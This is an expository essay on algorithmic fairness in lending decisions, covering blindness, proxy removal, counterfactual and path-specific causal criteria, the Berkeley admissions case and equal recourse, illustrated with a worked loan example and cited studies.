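Suppose a lender went further and removed everything that carried information about the group, alone or in combination. In the loan example, it would have to give up income, the only feature it has. It could then approve everyone, refuse everyone or draw lots, and in each case the two groups would have the same expected approval rate. More generally, if a set of features, taken together, is statistically independent of A, then any decision calculated from those features alone is also independent of A. Removing all information about the group therefore guarantees demographic parity, which means equal expected approval rates across groups.

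The lender might try to keep the useful part of income and remove only its connection with the group. Rule 2 does this completely, because the adjusted income is 40 + 10U for every applicant and U has the same distribution in both groups. The rule approves 75 per cent of each group, but the lender has to use A to apply it, and so is no longer blind to A.

Sharma's method avoids using the protected attribute A when it makes a decision, but only by using A, or an estimate of it, during training. The remaining features can also jointly indicate who is likely to belong to the group, and the correction relies on this redundant encoding to reduce the capacity of one feature. The method is formally blind, since A is not an input, but it offers little to someone who valued blindness because it kept the lender from thinking about groups at all.

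Other methods use outcomes explicitly. In *Automating Procedurally Fair Feature Selection in Machine Learning*, Belitz, Jiang and Bosch (2021) select features by a score equal to accuracy minus a penalty for unfairness, which has an adjustable weight and is measured with six statistical metrics. They call the approach procedural because it works by selecting inputs, but it rejects features for their effect on these metrics, whether or not anyone objects to using those features as reasons for a decision.

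Whether a policy against proxies is still procedural therefore depends on how it defines a proxy. A lender that removes only the features that predict repayment solely through group membership is still examining the grounds for its decisions. In the loan example, it would keep income and the 25-point gap that comes with it. If the lender keeps removing features until nothing left in the file varies with the group, it has adopted demographic parity, even if its list of inputs never included group membership.

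## Requiring that the attribute make no causal difference to the decision

Many researchers think discrimination is wrong because race or sex causes a decision, by whatever route. On their view, blindness and looking for proxies both miss this, because a list of inputs tells us little about what caused the decision. Q1 earns 40 instead of 50 because employers underpay the disadvantaged group, and a lender using Rule 1 refuses Q1 for earning 40. Group membership therefore caused the refusal, although the lender never looked at it.

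American courts have described discrimination in similar terms. In 1996 a federal appeals court wrote that the question in such cases is whether the employer would have treated a worker the same way if the worker's race had been different, all else being equal. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, cite this passage to support treating discrimination as a matter of cause and effect. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, make the moral argument that it is unfair for people to do better or worse because of things outside their control, so designers of decision systems should reduce the causal influence of such things as far as they can.

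These arguments support different demands. If "all else being equal" means an equal income, Q1 has no complaint, because Rule 1 would also refuse a member of the advantaged group who earned 40. If the objection is that people should not suffer for something they cannot control, it also applies to Q1's lower income. Causal criteria differ mainly in how far back along the chain of causes a decision-maker has to go.

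Supporters of causal definitions agree that comparing rates is not enough. Nabi and Shpitser imagine an employer in a state that forbids discrimination against people with past convictions. Half the applicants are men, and 99 per cent of the men and 1 per cent of the women have a conviction. The employer hires 6 per cent of men with a conviction and 20 per cent of men without one, compared with 1 per cent of women with a conviction and 5 per cent of women without one. It therefore hires 5.95 per cent of all applicants with convictions and 5.15 per cent of those without, so it does not appear to discriminate against people with convictions. But its preference for men masks this discrimination, because nearly everyone with a conviction is a man. If convictions were assigned at random, the employer would hire 3.5 per cent of applicants with a conviction and 12.5 per cent of those without one.

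### The same decision for the counterfactual twin

Counterfactual fairness makes the more far-reaching demand exact. Let X be the rest of a person's file, and let D_a be the decision the person would get if A were set to a and their background factors stayed as they are. According to Kusner and colleagues, a rule is counterfactually fair if, for every file x and every pair of values a and a′,

P(D_a = d | X = x, A = a) = P(D_a′ = d | X = x, A = a).

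Both sides describe the same person, about whom the lender knows the same facts, and differ only in the imagined value of A. The definition uses probabilities because the lender can't be certain of the background factors from a real file.

In the loan example, the file determines what each applicant's twin earns. Q1 earns 40 and has a twin who earns 50. Rule 1 refuses Q1 and approves the twin, so it is not counterfactually fair. It also fails for P1, who gets the loan while the twin, who earns 40, does not. Rule 1 gives the other six applicants the same answer in either group. Rule 2 adds 10 to Q1's income and nothing to the twin's, so both have an adjusted income of 50 and both are approved. It treats every pair of twins alike, because the adjusted income is 40 + 10U in either group.

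No useful blind rule could do the same. A blind rule can use only income, and the twins' incomes are 30 and 40, 40 and 50, 50 and 60, and 60 and 70. To treat both members of each pair alike, the rule must treat 30 like 40, 40 like 50, and so on up to 70, which means approving everyone or refusing everyone. The causal criterion can therefore require a useful rule to use the protected attribute, which blindness forbids.

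Kusner and colleagues reach this conclusion with an example about car insurance. Aggressive drivers (U) have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group (A) also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than others. Suppose the preference for red is X = αA + βU and the accident rate is Y = γU. An insurer that predicts accidents from the car alone will overcharge the group that likes red. If it fits an ordinary linear regression to both the car and race, the prediction is (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A. Substituting αA + βU for X cancels the race terms and leaves γU, so in this example including race makes the prediction both fair and more accurate.

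This works only because neither race nor car colour affects accidents. Income does affect repayment, so a program trained on both income and group would use only income, which predicts repayment perfectly, and arrive at Rule 1. To get Rule 2, somebody has to decide to correct the incomes. Even a perfect forecast of repayment fails the test, since Q1 would default and Q1's twin would repay. Kusner and colleagues accept this consequence. They say that if group membership affects repayment because society treats the groups differently, a lender should base its decision only on the part of repayment that can be predicted from things the attribute does not influence. Whether Q1 would benefit from a loan that Q1 cannot repay is a separate question.

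A weaker criterion would require only that the average approval rate stay the same if everyone's group were changed. Kusner and colleagues object that this allows a rule to discriminate strongly against half the population and in favour of the other half. A lender that approved P2, P3, Q0 and Q1 and refused the other four would satisfy this criterion, with approval rates of 50 per cent in both groups, yet each of the eight would have received the opposite decision in the other group. Equal approval rates therefore do not establish counterfactual fairness, although some researchers have claimed that the two are equivalent.

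### The law-school experiment of 2017

Kusner and colleagues tried out their criterion on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task was to predict a student's average first-year grade from their earlier grades and their score on the entrance exam, the LSAT. The researchers believed that race and sex had influenced all three, so they could not take the safest approach, which is to use only observed features that the attribute does not affect.

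They built two fair predictors on stronger assumptions. One assumed that a hidden quantity, which they called knowledge, influences all the grades and scores and is independent of race and sex. It estimated each student's knowledge and predicted from that. The other used race and sex to predict earlier grades and LSAT scores, and kept only the amount by which each student did better or worse than predicted. They compared both with a standard model that used everything and a blind model that left out race and sex. They trained all four on 80 per cent of the students and tested them on the rest. The last column gives the root-mean-square error, a measure of how far the predictions typically fell from the true grade.

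| Predictor | What it uses | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Earlier grades, LSAT, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | Earlier grades and LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | What is left of grades and LSAT after allowing for race and sex | 0.918 |
| Fair K | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair predictors' errors were about 5 and 6 per cent larger than the full model's. That increase is modest, and it may overstate the loss of accuracy, because the comparison measures error against first-year grades that the researchers thought race and sex had biased.

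The experiment is much weaker evidence that the predictors were fair. To check the full and blind models, Kusner and colleagues assumed that their own model of hidden knowledge was true, used it to simulate students with their actual and altered race or sex, and compared the predictions. Both models' predictions changed when race changed, though the blind model's changed less. Neither model's predictions changed much when sex changed, because the fitted model of knowledge contained only a weak link from sex to grades and scores. The check would not have revealed errors in that model. The researchers reply that it is normal to test causal methods on simulated data that fit their assumptions. This is true, but the experiment therefore illustrates the method and does not show that real law students would be treated fairly. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*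 (2024) later used the same survey to compare this criterion with one that does not involve hypothetical interventions on the attribute, and found that the two can favour different models.

### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Counterfactual fairness combines all of the attribute's effects on a decision, while other criteria separate direct effects from indirect ones. A direct effect goes straight from the attribute A to the decision, and an indirect effect passes through a mediator, such as income. To isolate the direct effect, one changes the value of A given to the decision rule but holds income at the level it would have had without the change. To isolate the indirect effect, one sets income to the level it would have had if A had changed but leaves the value of A given to the rule as it was.

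If A is set to 0 for every applicant, incomes are 40, 50, 60 and 70, and both rules approve 75 per cent. Changing A to 1 along one route at a time changes the approval rate by the following amounts, in percentage points.

| | Direct only | Through income only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 0 | −25 | −25 |
| Rule 2 | +25 | −25 | 0 |

A has no direct effect on the decision under Rule 1 because the rule doesn't use it, while under Rule 2 its direct effect is just large enough to offset the lower incomes.

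Groups can also differ in ways that the attribute does not cause. Suppose that people from one region are more likely to belong to the disadvantaged group, and the region's poor schools lower the pay of everyone from there. The disadvantaged group would then earn less on average even if group membership made no difference to anyone's income. The resulting gap in approvals is called a spurious effect, and the region is a confounder, meaning a common cause of the attribute and the decision.

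Counterfactual fairness does not cover spurious effects, which can be large. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, examined the scores that COMPAS gives to defendants. African-American defendants were about 25 percentage points more likely than others to get a score above 5 out of 10. Rho and colleagues derived a causal diagram from the data and some background assumptions, and it has no arrows leading from race to the score, either directly or through a defendant's record. COMPAS therefore counts as counterfactually fair by race, and the entire gap counts as spurious. They argue that the gap is still unfair, at least when the variables behind it are not fully known.

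The result here depends more on the diagram than on any of the estimates. With no arrows out of race, the direct and indirect effects are zero by assumption. But when Rho and colleagues introduce their method, they use a diagram in which race affects a defendant's record, because judges may punish the same conduct more harshly depending on the defendant's race. Adding that arrow could turn part of the "spurious" gap into an indirect effect.

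### Forbidding some routes and allowing others

Once the causal routes from the attribute to the decision are distinguished, a criterion can forbid some and allow the rest. Blindness is the mildest such criterion. *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* (2020) notes that leaving the attribute out of a predictor completely removes its direct effect, but not its other effects. At the other extreme, forbidding every route gives counterfactual fairness, according to the survey *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022).

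Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, describe two attitudes to the cases in between. A sceptic distrusts every route from the attribute to the decision unless it passes through what they call a resolving variable, one that the attribute influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. Any route without such a variable is unresolved discrimination. If income is a resolving variable, Rule 1 is in the clear, and if it is not, Rule 1 discriminates. A benevolent observer starts from the opposite presumption and allows every route except those that pass through a proxy, such as a name or a language spoken at home. For this observer, a prediction R is free of proxy discrimination if forcing the proxy P to any value would leave the distribution of predictions the same:

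P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)),

where "do" marks an intervention.

A predictor may have to use the proxy as an input to satisfy this condition. In one of the paper's examples, the attribute A and the proxy P both influence another feature, X = αA + βP + N, where N stands for unrelated causes. A prediction based on X alone would change with P, so the predictor uses X − βP instead, which removes the proxy's contribution. The attribute's separate influence, αA, remains, but the benevolent observer does not object to it.

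Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that no criterion calculated only from the observed data can generally determine whether an optimal predictor contains unresolved discrimination. Two different causal structures can produce exactly the same data, so a given route from the attribute to the decision may exist in one but not the other, even though the rates are identical.

Nabi and Shpitser judge individual causal paths instead of labelling variables. They define discrimination as an effect along particular forbidden paths, estimate it, and then look for a "fair world", the probability distribution closest to the real one in which that effect lies within a chosen tolerance. Because new applicants still come from the real world, the method averages over any variable that the attribute has influenced along a forbidden path, which discards the information that variable carries about the individual.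 If the path through income were forbidden, the lender could no longer tell Q1 from Q3.

Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, keep such variables but correct them. Their method infers each person's background factors, sets the attribute to a baseline value along the forbidden links only, and recomputes the affected features. For Q1, it infers U = 1, removes the deduction of 10, and uses a corrected income of 50. Applying the lender's original threshold to corrected incomes gives Rule 2. Q1 and Q3 remain distinguishable, but the method needs a full model of how income arises, whereas the averaging method can sometimes work with less.

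Drago Plečko and Elias Bareinboim also include spurious effects. Their framework, set out in *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022), splits the observed gap between groups into direct, indirect and spurious parts. The analyst then judges whether each part is justified by business necessity, a defence in American law for using a criterion that a business needs even though it falls harder on one group. Sometimes the three parts are too coarse. If a lender may consider one confounder but not another, the analyst has to separate the permitted and forbidden influences within the spurious effect. *Mind the Gap* (2024) applies the test twice, to the predicted score and to the conversion of that score into a yes or no. The second test is necessary because a threshold can turn a tiny difference in scores, say 0.49 against 0.51, into refusal for one applicant and approval for another.

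### The Berkeley admissions case

All these methods need somebody to say which routes are unfair. Researchers most often illustrate this with graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in autumn 1973. The university admitted about 44 per cent of its 8,442 male applicants and 35 per cent of its 4,321 female applicants. When the statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues looked at each department separately, they found no significant pattern against women.

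Such a reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose one department admits 60 per cent of its applicants and another admits 20 per cent, and neither treats the sexes differently. If 70 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women apply to the first, and the rest apply to the second, 48 per cent of men and 32 per cent of women will get in overall. At Berkeley, women applied more often to departments that were harder to get into. Sex seemed to affect admission through the choice of department but not directly.

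Chiappa and Gillam state that the effect through department choice "is not unfair". Kusner and colleagues agree in an appendix, but only if the choice is regarded as under the applicant's control. Bickel and his colleagues cleared the admissions committees but did not think the result was innocent. Loftus and colleagues point out that Bickel's article says women are "shunted by their socialisation and education" towards crowded and poorly funded fields. These researchers disagree about how free a choice has to be before the chooser is responsible for its consequences, not about any arrow in the diagram.

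A year after the paper with Gillam, Chiappa took a more cautious position in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019), written with William Isaac. On their account, the causal path from sex to admission through department choice may be fair with respect to the college's own conduct, but unfair as a matter of social responsibility if women's choices result from discouragement. The path is also unfair if the college lowers admission rates in the departments that women prefer. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) illustrates this last case with two universities. One uses an applicant's choice of department only to fill the right number of places in each, while the other uses it to keep women out. Their causal diagrams are identical, because in both universities sex influences department choice and department choice influences admission.

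A department can also be at fault for the first half of the route. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, raises the possibility that a department advertised its programme in a way that put women off. An analyst who called the whole route fair because applicants choose freely would then excuse the university for something it did. A route that is fair in one setting may also be unfair in another. Nabi and Shpitser observe that a fitness test may be a reasonable requirement for construction work but not for accountancy, even though the route from sex through test result to hiring decision looks the same in both.

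Even the absence of a direct effect at Berkeley is less certain than the textbook story suggests. The statistician William Kruskal objected in the 1970s that something might influence both an applicant's choice of department and their chance of admission. If the women who applied to a department were better prepared than the men, equal admission rates would mean that the department held women to a higher standard.

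Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, worked out what the figures can establish if such hidden causes may exist. If sex has no direct effect on admission, then for each department

P(applies there and gets in | woman) + P(applies there and is rejected | man) ≤ 1,

and the same must hold with the sexes swapped. A violation would reveal unfair treatment, given their other assumptions. The data from the six largest departments show no violation, but this does not clear the university, because biased decisions can satisfy the inequalities too. Bhadane and colleagues conclude that the fairness of the admissions is "undecidable" from these data.

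The inequalities are easy to satisfy, because the sum can exceed 1 only if a single department attracts a very large share of all applicants. The same calculation gives limits on the direct effect, but they are so wide that we can learn little about it from the rates. If a department receives a tenth of the men and a tenth of the women and admits half of each, the direct effect of being a woman could lie anywhere between −90 and +90 percentage points.

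### What no experiment can settle

Researchers could help test whether sex affects admission at Berkeley by sending departments identical applications under male and female names, as they have done with employers. Counterfactual fairness is harder to test, because it depends on what would have happened to each individual in the other group, and nobody can observe the same person in both groups.

In a second model of the loan applicants, income is still 40 + 10U in the advantaged group but is 60 − 10U in the disadvantaged group, so whatever raises pay in one group lowers it in the other. The advantaged group still earns 40, 50, 60 or 70, and the disadvantaged group still earns 30, 40, 50 or 60, all equally often. Even if an experimenter could assign people to groups at random, the expected results would be the same under both models. But the models give applicants different twins. In the original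 model, a disadvantaged applicant who earns 30 has U = 0 and a twin who earns 40, and Rule 2 refuses both. In the new model, that applicant has U = 3 and a twin who earns 70, whom Rule 2 approves. Rule 2 is therefore counterfactually fair if the original model is true but not if the new one is.

The new model is far-fetched, but subtler alternatives are more plausible. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, compares a model in which the same background factor affects a person in either group with one in which each group has its own, related factor. It seems reasonable to be unsure which is right, since people's luck in one job market need not match the luck they would have had in another. No experiment can distinguish the two models, yet a predictor can be counterfactually fair under one and not the other.

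Silva, who helped formulate the original criterion, does not regard this as a new objection to it. The 2017 paper already called such assumptions "in general unfalsifiable" and recommended treating a causal model as a provisional conjecture. Silva also mentions the statistician Philip Dawid, who considers counterfactual assumptions metaphysical but accepts that some questions require them. Experiments can measure average effects, at least in principle, but a criterion based on those would again allow the lender that reverses everybody's decision while keeping the averages equal.

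### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

A more modest approach is to ask what holds in every model that fits the data. In the loan example, suppose an analyst knows each group's incomes and assumes that nothing influences both group and income. Rule 1 approves 75 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other, so group membership must change the decision for at least 25 per cent of people, and could change it for as many as 75 per cent. Rule 2 approves 75 per cent of each group, so group membership could change the decision for anywhere from 0 to 50 per cent of people. The analyst can therefore conclude that Rule 1 violates the requirement without knowing which model is true, but cannot tell whether Rule 2 does.

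Rho and colleagues compute intervals of this kind for more complicated cases. Their program first searches for causal diagrams that fit the data, and discards any that conflict with background knowledge, such as a diagram in which a criminal charge affects someone's age. It then samples many possible distributions of the hidden factors, and functions linking them to the observed variables, and calculates the effect of interest for each sample. It reports a range that contains 95 per cent of those effects. In a test on 50,000 simulated cases, the ranges contained the true effects.

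On the COMPAS data, some of the ranges were too wide to be useful. The range for the spurious effect of sex on the chance of a high score ran from about −13 to +15 percentage points, so even the direction of the effect is unclear. The ranges also depend on how the program weights the possibilities it samples, so a model outside the range may still fit the data. Rho and colleagues suggest using the smallest and largest sampled values to approximate the worst case, though this makes the ranges even wider.

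Sensitivity analysis measures how wrong the assumptions behind a conclusion could be before the conclusion fails. *Sensitivity Analysis to Unobserved Confounding with Copula-based Normalizing Flows* (2025) divides the methods into two families. One calculates limits on an effect for each assumed strength of hidden confounding, and the other calculates how strong the confounding would have to be to account for the whole effect. An auditor can then argue about whether confounding of that strength is plausible, which is easier than arguing about whether any exists.

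*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) includes a sensitivity analysis for confounding in a fairness audit. The audit finds a system non-compliant if a measure of causal harm exceeds 0.05. In one case, the researchers raised the assumed strength of confounding from 0 to 1.5 on their scale, and the lower end of the 95 per cent interval was still about 0.21, so the system remained non-compliant. This is better evidence than a single estimate, though someone who suspects stronger confounding could still dispute it. As another precaution, Kusner and colleagues mention training a predictor to be approximately fair under several rival causal models at once.

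### Who bears the cost of an allowed route

These methods deal with uncertainty about what causes what, but they don't determine which causal routes are unfair. The causal criteria are procedural in form, since they examine how a decision comes about rather than how many people in each group get loans, yet applying them requires a judgment about substantive fairness. Even if the lender and a disadvantaged applicant agree on every equation in the loan example, they still have to settle whether the lender may rely on income. If it may, Q1 bears the burden of the employers' discrimination. If it may not, the lender bears at least part of that burden by making a loan that Q1 will not repay. Who should bear it is a question of substantive fairness.

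Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, show that demographic parity and predictive parity lie at opposite ends of a range set by which routes between the protected attribute and the decision count as business necessity. If business necessity covers no route, the decision-maker has to remove every difference between the groups, including spurious ones, and the result is demographic parity. If it covers every route, the decision-maker may pass on all the differences that help to predict the outcome, and the appropriate standard is predictive parity.

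## Requiring that the attribute make no difference to the cost of reversing a refusal

Many refused applicants try again, perhaps after looking for better-paid work or paying off debts, or by asking for a smaller loan. How much they have to change can depend on their group. In the loan example, Rule 1 refuses Q0, who earns 30,000 and would have to earn 20,000 more a year to qualify. Q0's counterfactual twin earns 40,000 and would need only 10,000 more. This difference does not violate counterfactual fairness, because the rule refuses them both.

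Researchers use "recourse" to mean the changes that would turn a refusal into an approval, and they define its cost as the least effort needed to get approved. American law requires a lender that refuses credit to state its principal reasons. Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, point out that this duty rests on the assumption that applicants can work out what to change, and does not address whether the change is equally hard for different groups. The stated reasons are also often too vague to act on. Bell, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity*, cite a standard code, "too many bankcards with high balance compared to credit limit", which does not tell the applicant how many cards are too many. They know of no public dataset on people acting on recourse, and it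 seems to them that no real bank issues the precise instructions usually described in this research. The evidence on fair recourse therefore comes from simulations and from data collected for other purposes.

### From distance to the cost of an action

The simplest measure of cost is how far a refused file lies from the nearest file that the classifier would approve. Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, define it for a file x as

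r(x) = the smallest d(x, x′) over all files x′ that the classifier approves,

where d(x, x′) is a distance that stands for the effort of turning x into x′. In the loan example the file contains only income, so the distance is the shortfall. Under Rule 1, P0 and Q1 are each 10 short and Q0 is 20 short. When a file has several features, somebody has to decide how their units compare, for instance how many points on a credit score are as hard to gain as 1,000 in income. Gupta and colleagues allow for such weights, but set them all to 1 in their experiments.

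Measuring cost by distance assumes that the applicant can change each entry in her file separately. Suppose a lender adds income to savings, and an applicant is 30,000 short. If cost is the total she must add to the two figures, it is 30,000 however she divides it. But if she saves 500 of every extra 1,000 she earns, raising her income by 20,000 also adds 10,000 to her savings, so the cost of qualifying is only the 20,000 rise in income.

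Von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, therefore replace the nearest file with the cheapest action:

r_causal(v) = the smallest c(θ, v) over all feasible actions θ after which the classifier approves.

Here v is the person's file, including their group, θ is an intervention such as raising one's income to 50,000, and c(θ, v) is the cost of that action to this person. One predicts the file after the action using the same three steps as for a counterfactual twin, but the intervention changes something the applicant can act on instead of their group. Knock-on effects do not always help. Longer hours might bring childcare bills that reduce savings, and Fang and colleagues note that causal cost can be higher or lower than distance.

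### Three criteria for equal recourse

Gupta and colleagues require the average distance to be the same among the refused members of each group. With E for the average and D = 0 for a refusal,

E[r | D = 0, A = 0] = E[r | D = 0, A = 1].

Von Kügelgen and colleagues propose two further criteria. One is the same equation with r_causal in place of r. The other compares each person with their twin, and requires that for every person v and every group a,

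r_causal(v) = r_causal(v_a),

where v_a is the file v would have had in group a. An approved person has a cost of zero. Raimondi, Lawrence and Chockler (2022), in *Equality of Effort via Algorithmic Recourse*, likewise measure the least cost of reversing a decision both for individuals and, on average, for groups.

In the loan example, distance and causal cost are the same, because income is the only feature.

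| | Refused, advantaged group | Refused, disadvantaged group | Gap in averages | Largest gap between twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | P0 needs 10 | Q0 needs 20, Q1 needs 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Rule 2 | P0 needs 10 | Q0 needs 10 | 0 | 0 |

Averages over refused applicants can mislead because the classifier also determines who is included in them. Suppose a bank manager overrode Rule 1 and lent to Q1. Nobody would be worse off, but the disadvantaged group's average cost would rise from 15 to 20 and the gap would double. A lender could also shrink a gap by refusing more people who fall only slightly short. Comparing twins avoids this problem and also detects cases where the group averages are equal but individuals' costs would change with their group. However, it requires a causal model detailed enough to describe the twins, which involves untestable assumptions.

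Gupta and colleagues defend equal recourse by appealing to agency. They argue that people should be able to do something about a decision that harms them, and that a lender should not be able to offer one group "token recourse" while covertly discriminating. They answer the complaint that equal recourse lowers the bar for disadvantaged people by arguing that the complaint assumes the bar was set correctly. That reply works against a lender whose threshold is arbitrary or biased, but not against Rule 1, whose threshold is exactly the income at which people start to repay.

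### Equal decisions with unequal recourse

One might expect recourse to look after itself once the decisions are fair. Von Kügelgen and colleagues show that it does not, with a model in which a person's income, measured from the approval threshold, is

X = (2 − A)U.

The lender approves when X is positive. Since 2 − A is either 2 or 1, X always has the same sign as U, so twins always get the same decision and the rule is counterfactually fair. But take someone with U = −1. In group 0 they have X = −2 and must gain 2 to reach the threshold, while in group 1 they have X = −1 and must gain 1. (In this model it is group 0 that is worse off.)

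The rule also satisfies the usual group criteria. If U follows a bell curve centred on zero, the rule approves half of each group, and if people repay exactly when X is positive, it makes no errors in either group. Yet if U has a standard deviation of 1, refused members of group 0 must raise X by about 1.6 on average to be approved, compared with 0.8 in group 1. Equal recourse doesn't guarantee equal decisions either. A lender could refuse nine in ten members of one group and one in ten of another, even if everyone it refuses falls short by the same amount.

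Von Kügelgen and colleagues add that their example depends on considering only the classifier's yes-or-no decision. If the classifier instead returned a probability of repayment that rose with X, the person at −2 would get a lower probability than their twin at −1, and the classifier would no longer be counterfactually fair. The unequal cost in this example therefore reflects a difference in scores that is lost when the threshold turns them into decisions.

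Leaving the attribute out of a classifier does not ensure equal recourse either, as Rule 1 shows. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) used data on 1,000 German borrowers to train a classifier without gender. They found that the cost of recourse could still differ between men and women with the same repayment record and similar predicted risk.

### A guarantee and the condition it needs

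Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that twins face the same cost of reversing a refusal if the classifier uses only features that the attribute does not influence and the twins can take the same actions at the same cost.

Because the attribute does not influence the features in use, a person and their twin start with identical values of them. An action also changes those values by the same amount for both, because it can affect them only through variables that the attribute does not influence. If the attribute influenced any of those variables, it would influence the features too. So any action that wins approval for one wins it for the other. If both can take each such action at the same cost, the minimum cost of reversing a refusal is the same for both.

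The attribute does not influence background factors either, so a lender that can infer them may use them too. Rule 2 does this, because its adjusted income depends only on U.

The guarantee depends largely on the proviso about actions and costs. Von Kügelgen and colleagues acknowledge that the proviso fails where law or social pressure keeps a group out of certain jobs or qualifications, which they treat as a separate source of discrimination. But the two sources will often be the same. Under Rule 2, Q0 and P0 each need another 10,000 a year. Suppose they can get it only by working longer hours, and employers pay the advantaged group 25 an hour and the disadvantaged group 20. Then P0 needs 400 extra hours a year and Q0 needs 500. If employers underpay a group, they probably underpay its extra hours too, so the proviso is likely to fail in the cases where people most want the guarantee.

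The actions themselves may also be unequally available. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* raises this as a general difficulty for fair recourse in causal models. Fang and colleagues give a good example, though they don't present it as one. They calculated five routes to approval for a refused mortgage applicant with an income of 92,000 dollars and a credit score of 662. The routes traded a higher income against a better credit score, but all five included finding a co-borrower, which may be easy for someone with a well-paid partner and impossible for someone without one.

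### Simulated applicants and census records

Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the guarantee on simulated data with three features. In the setting below, the attribute influenced two of the features, and the features did not affect one another. The classifiers were support vector machines, a standard type that looks for the boundary best separating approvals from refusals.

| What the classifier uses | Accuracy (%) | Largest gap between twins |
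|---|---|---|
| All features and the attribute | 86.5 | 1.63 |
| All features without the attribute | 86.4 | 1.80 |
| All features and the attribute, trained to equalise average distance | 68.1 | 1.36 |
| Only the feature that the attribute does not influence | 65.5 | 0 |
| That feature plus the background factors behind the other two | 86.5 | 0 |

The researchers gave the classifier in the last row the true background factors, which a lender would have to infer. They regard its accuracy as an upper bound, so a lender might not be able to achieve the same fairness without losing accuracy.

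The classifiers in the last two rows have another drawback, which the table does not show. Applicants cannot change their background factors, so under these classifiers they can act on only one feature instead of three. The three features counted equally in the rule that generated the data, so someone who can change only one has to move it about 1.7 times as far, by the researchers' measure of distance, as someone who can spread the change over all three. Twins face equal costs partly because both have lost their other options. If a classifier used only features that nobody could change, twins would be equal because neither would have any recourse. Gupta and colleagues set out to prevent this loss of agency.

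The researchers also used the Adult census records to train a classifier that predicted high earnings without using sex, age or nationality. They divided people into eight groups by sex, age (under 38 or not) and nationality (American or not). From each group they took 10 people classified as lower income and searched for the lowest-cost action that would change each prediction. The largest gap between two groups' average costs was 33.32. Individuals' costs differed from those of their twins by 24.32 on average and by 61.53 at most.

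These numbers depend heavily on the units. The largest gap was for a married non-American woman aged 38 or over who had finished high school and worked 25 hours a week without pay. Her lowest-cost way to change the prediction was to work 92 hours a week, at a cost of 67 (92 minus 25). Had she been an American man in the same age band, she could have changed it with a professional degree and a private-sector job, at a cost of 5.5. Each extra weekly hour therefore counts about as much as one step on the scale of educational levels, and years of professional training count for less than a tenth as much as the longer week. With more realistic weights, the gap might shrink or disappear.

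The recommended actions are more informative than their costs. All four non-American versions of this woman needed the 92-hour week to reverse the refusal, while three of the four American versions could do so with a degree. If the causal model is right, the classifier rewarded education differently depending on nationality, even though nationality was not one of its inputs. But the researchers had to learn the model's equations from the data, using a causal diagram from earlier work, and they cannot guarantee that the actions would work in reality.

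### Training a classifier to equalise effort

A lender that finds such a gap can retrain its classifier with a penalty for unequal recourse. Gupta and colleagues do this in rounds, because each change to the classifier also changes who is refused. In a simple case with two features, the boundary tilts towards the group that was further away. On four datasets about credit and reoffending, their linear version cut the gap in average distance by 52 to 90 per cent on the training data, but by only 0 to 29 per cent on new data. A more flexible version cut it by 23 to 55 per cent on new data. Accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point, much less than it did with the same method in the simulation above.

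The method can also fail badly when people respond to it. Bell and colleagues ran it in a simulation where refused applicants improved their files and reapplied. In one experiment, the decision boundary gradually rotated until applicants had to make their files worse to get approved.

Fang and colleagues apply the idea to American mortgages. They matched two sources to obtain the sex, finances and repayment records of 9,195 borrowers from 2018. Women and men had similar credit scores and repaid at almost the same rate, about 93 per cent. The researchers trained classifiers to satisfy demographic parity, equalised odds or predictive parity. Everyone in the data had received a mortgage, so the "refused" are those the classifier would have turned down. In each case, the refused women were on average further from approval than the refused men, but the size of the difference was unstable. Under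 demographic parity, the widest gap between the two distributions of effort averaged 12.5 percentage points over five runs, with a standard deviation of 9.3.

Penalizing the gap in distance reduced that gap by about 60 per cent at the strongest setting, with little change in accuracy. Penalizing the gap in causal effort reduced that gap by more than 90 per cent, but the predictions got worse and the lender's expected losses rose. Fang and colleagues suggest that the first penalty may have made the classifier stricter with borderline applicants. If so, part of the improvement may be illusory, because applicants who only just fail lower their group's average effort without making recourse easier for anyone.

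They treat unequal effort as a reason to look for a better model, not as evidence of unfair treatment in itself, because refused members of one group may be further from approval for reasons that bear on repayment. This is more defensible than requiring equal effort. Under Rule 1, for example, Q0 is further from approval than P0 because Q0 earns less, and income determines who repays.

### Changing incomes instead of the classifier

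Retraining makes the lender pay for a disparity it may not have caused. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that a society could instead change the process that produces the data, for example through subsidies or tax breaks. In the loan example, if employers stopped underpaying the disadvantaged group, Q1 would earn 50,000, repay the loan and qualify under Rule 1. Q0 would earn 40,000 and need another 10,000, like P0. Each person would get the same decision as their twin, and any shortfall would be the same. The lender would not have to change its rule or make loans it expected to lose money on.

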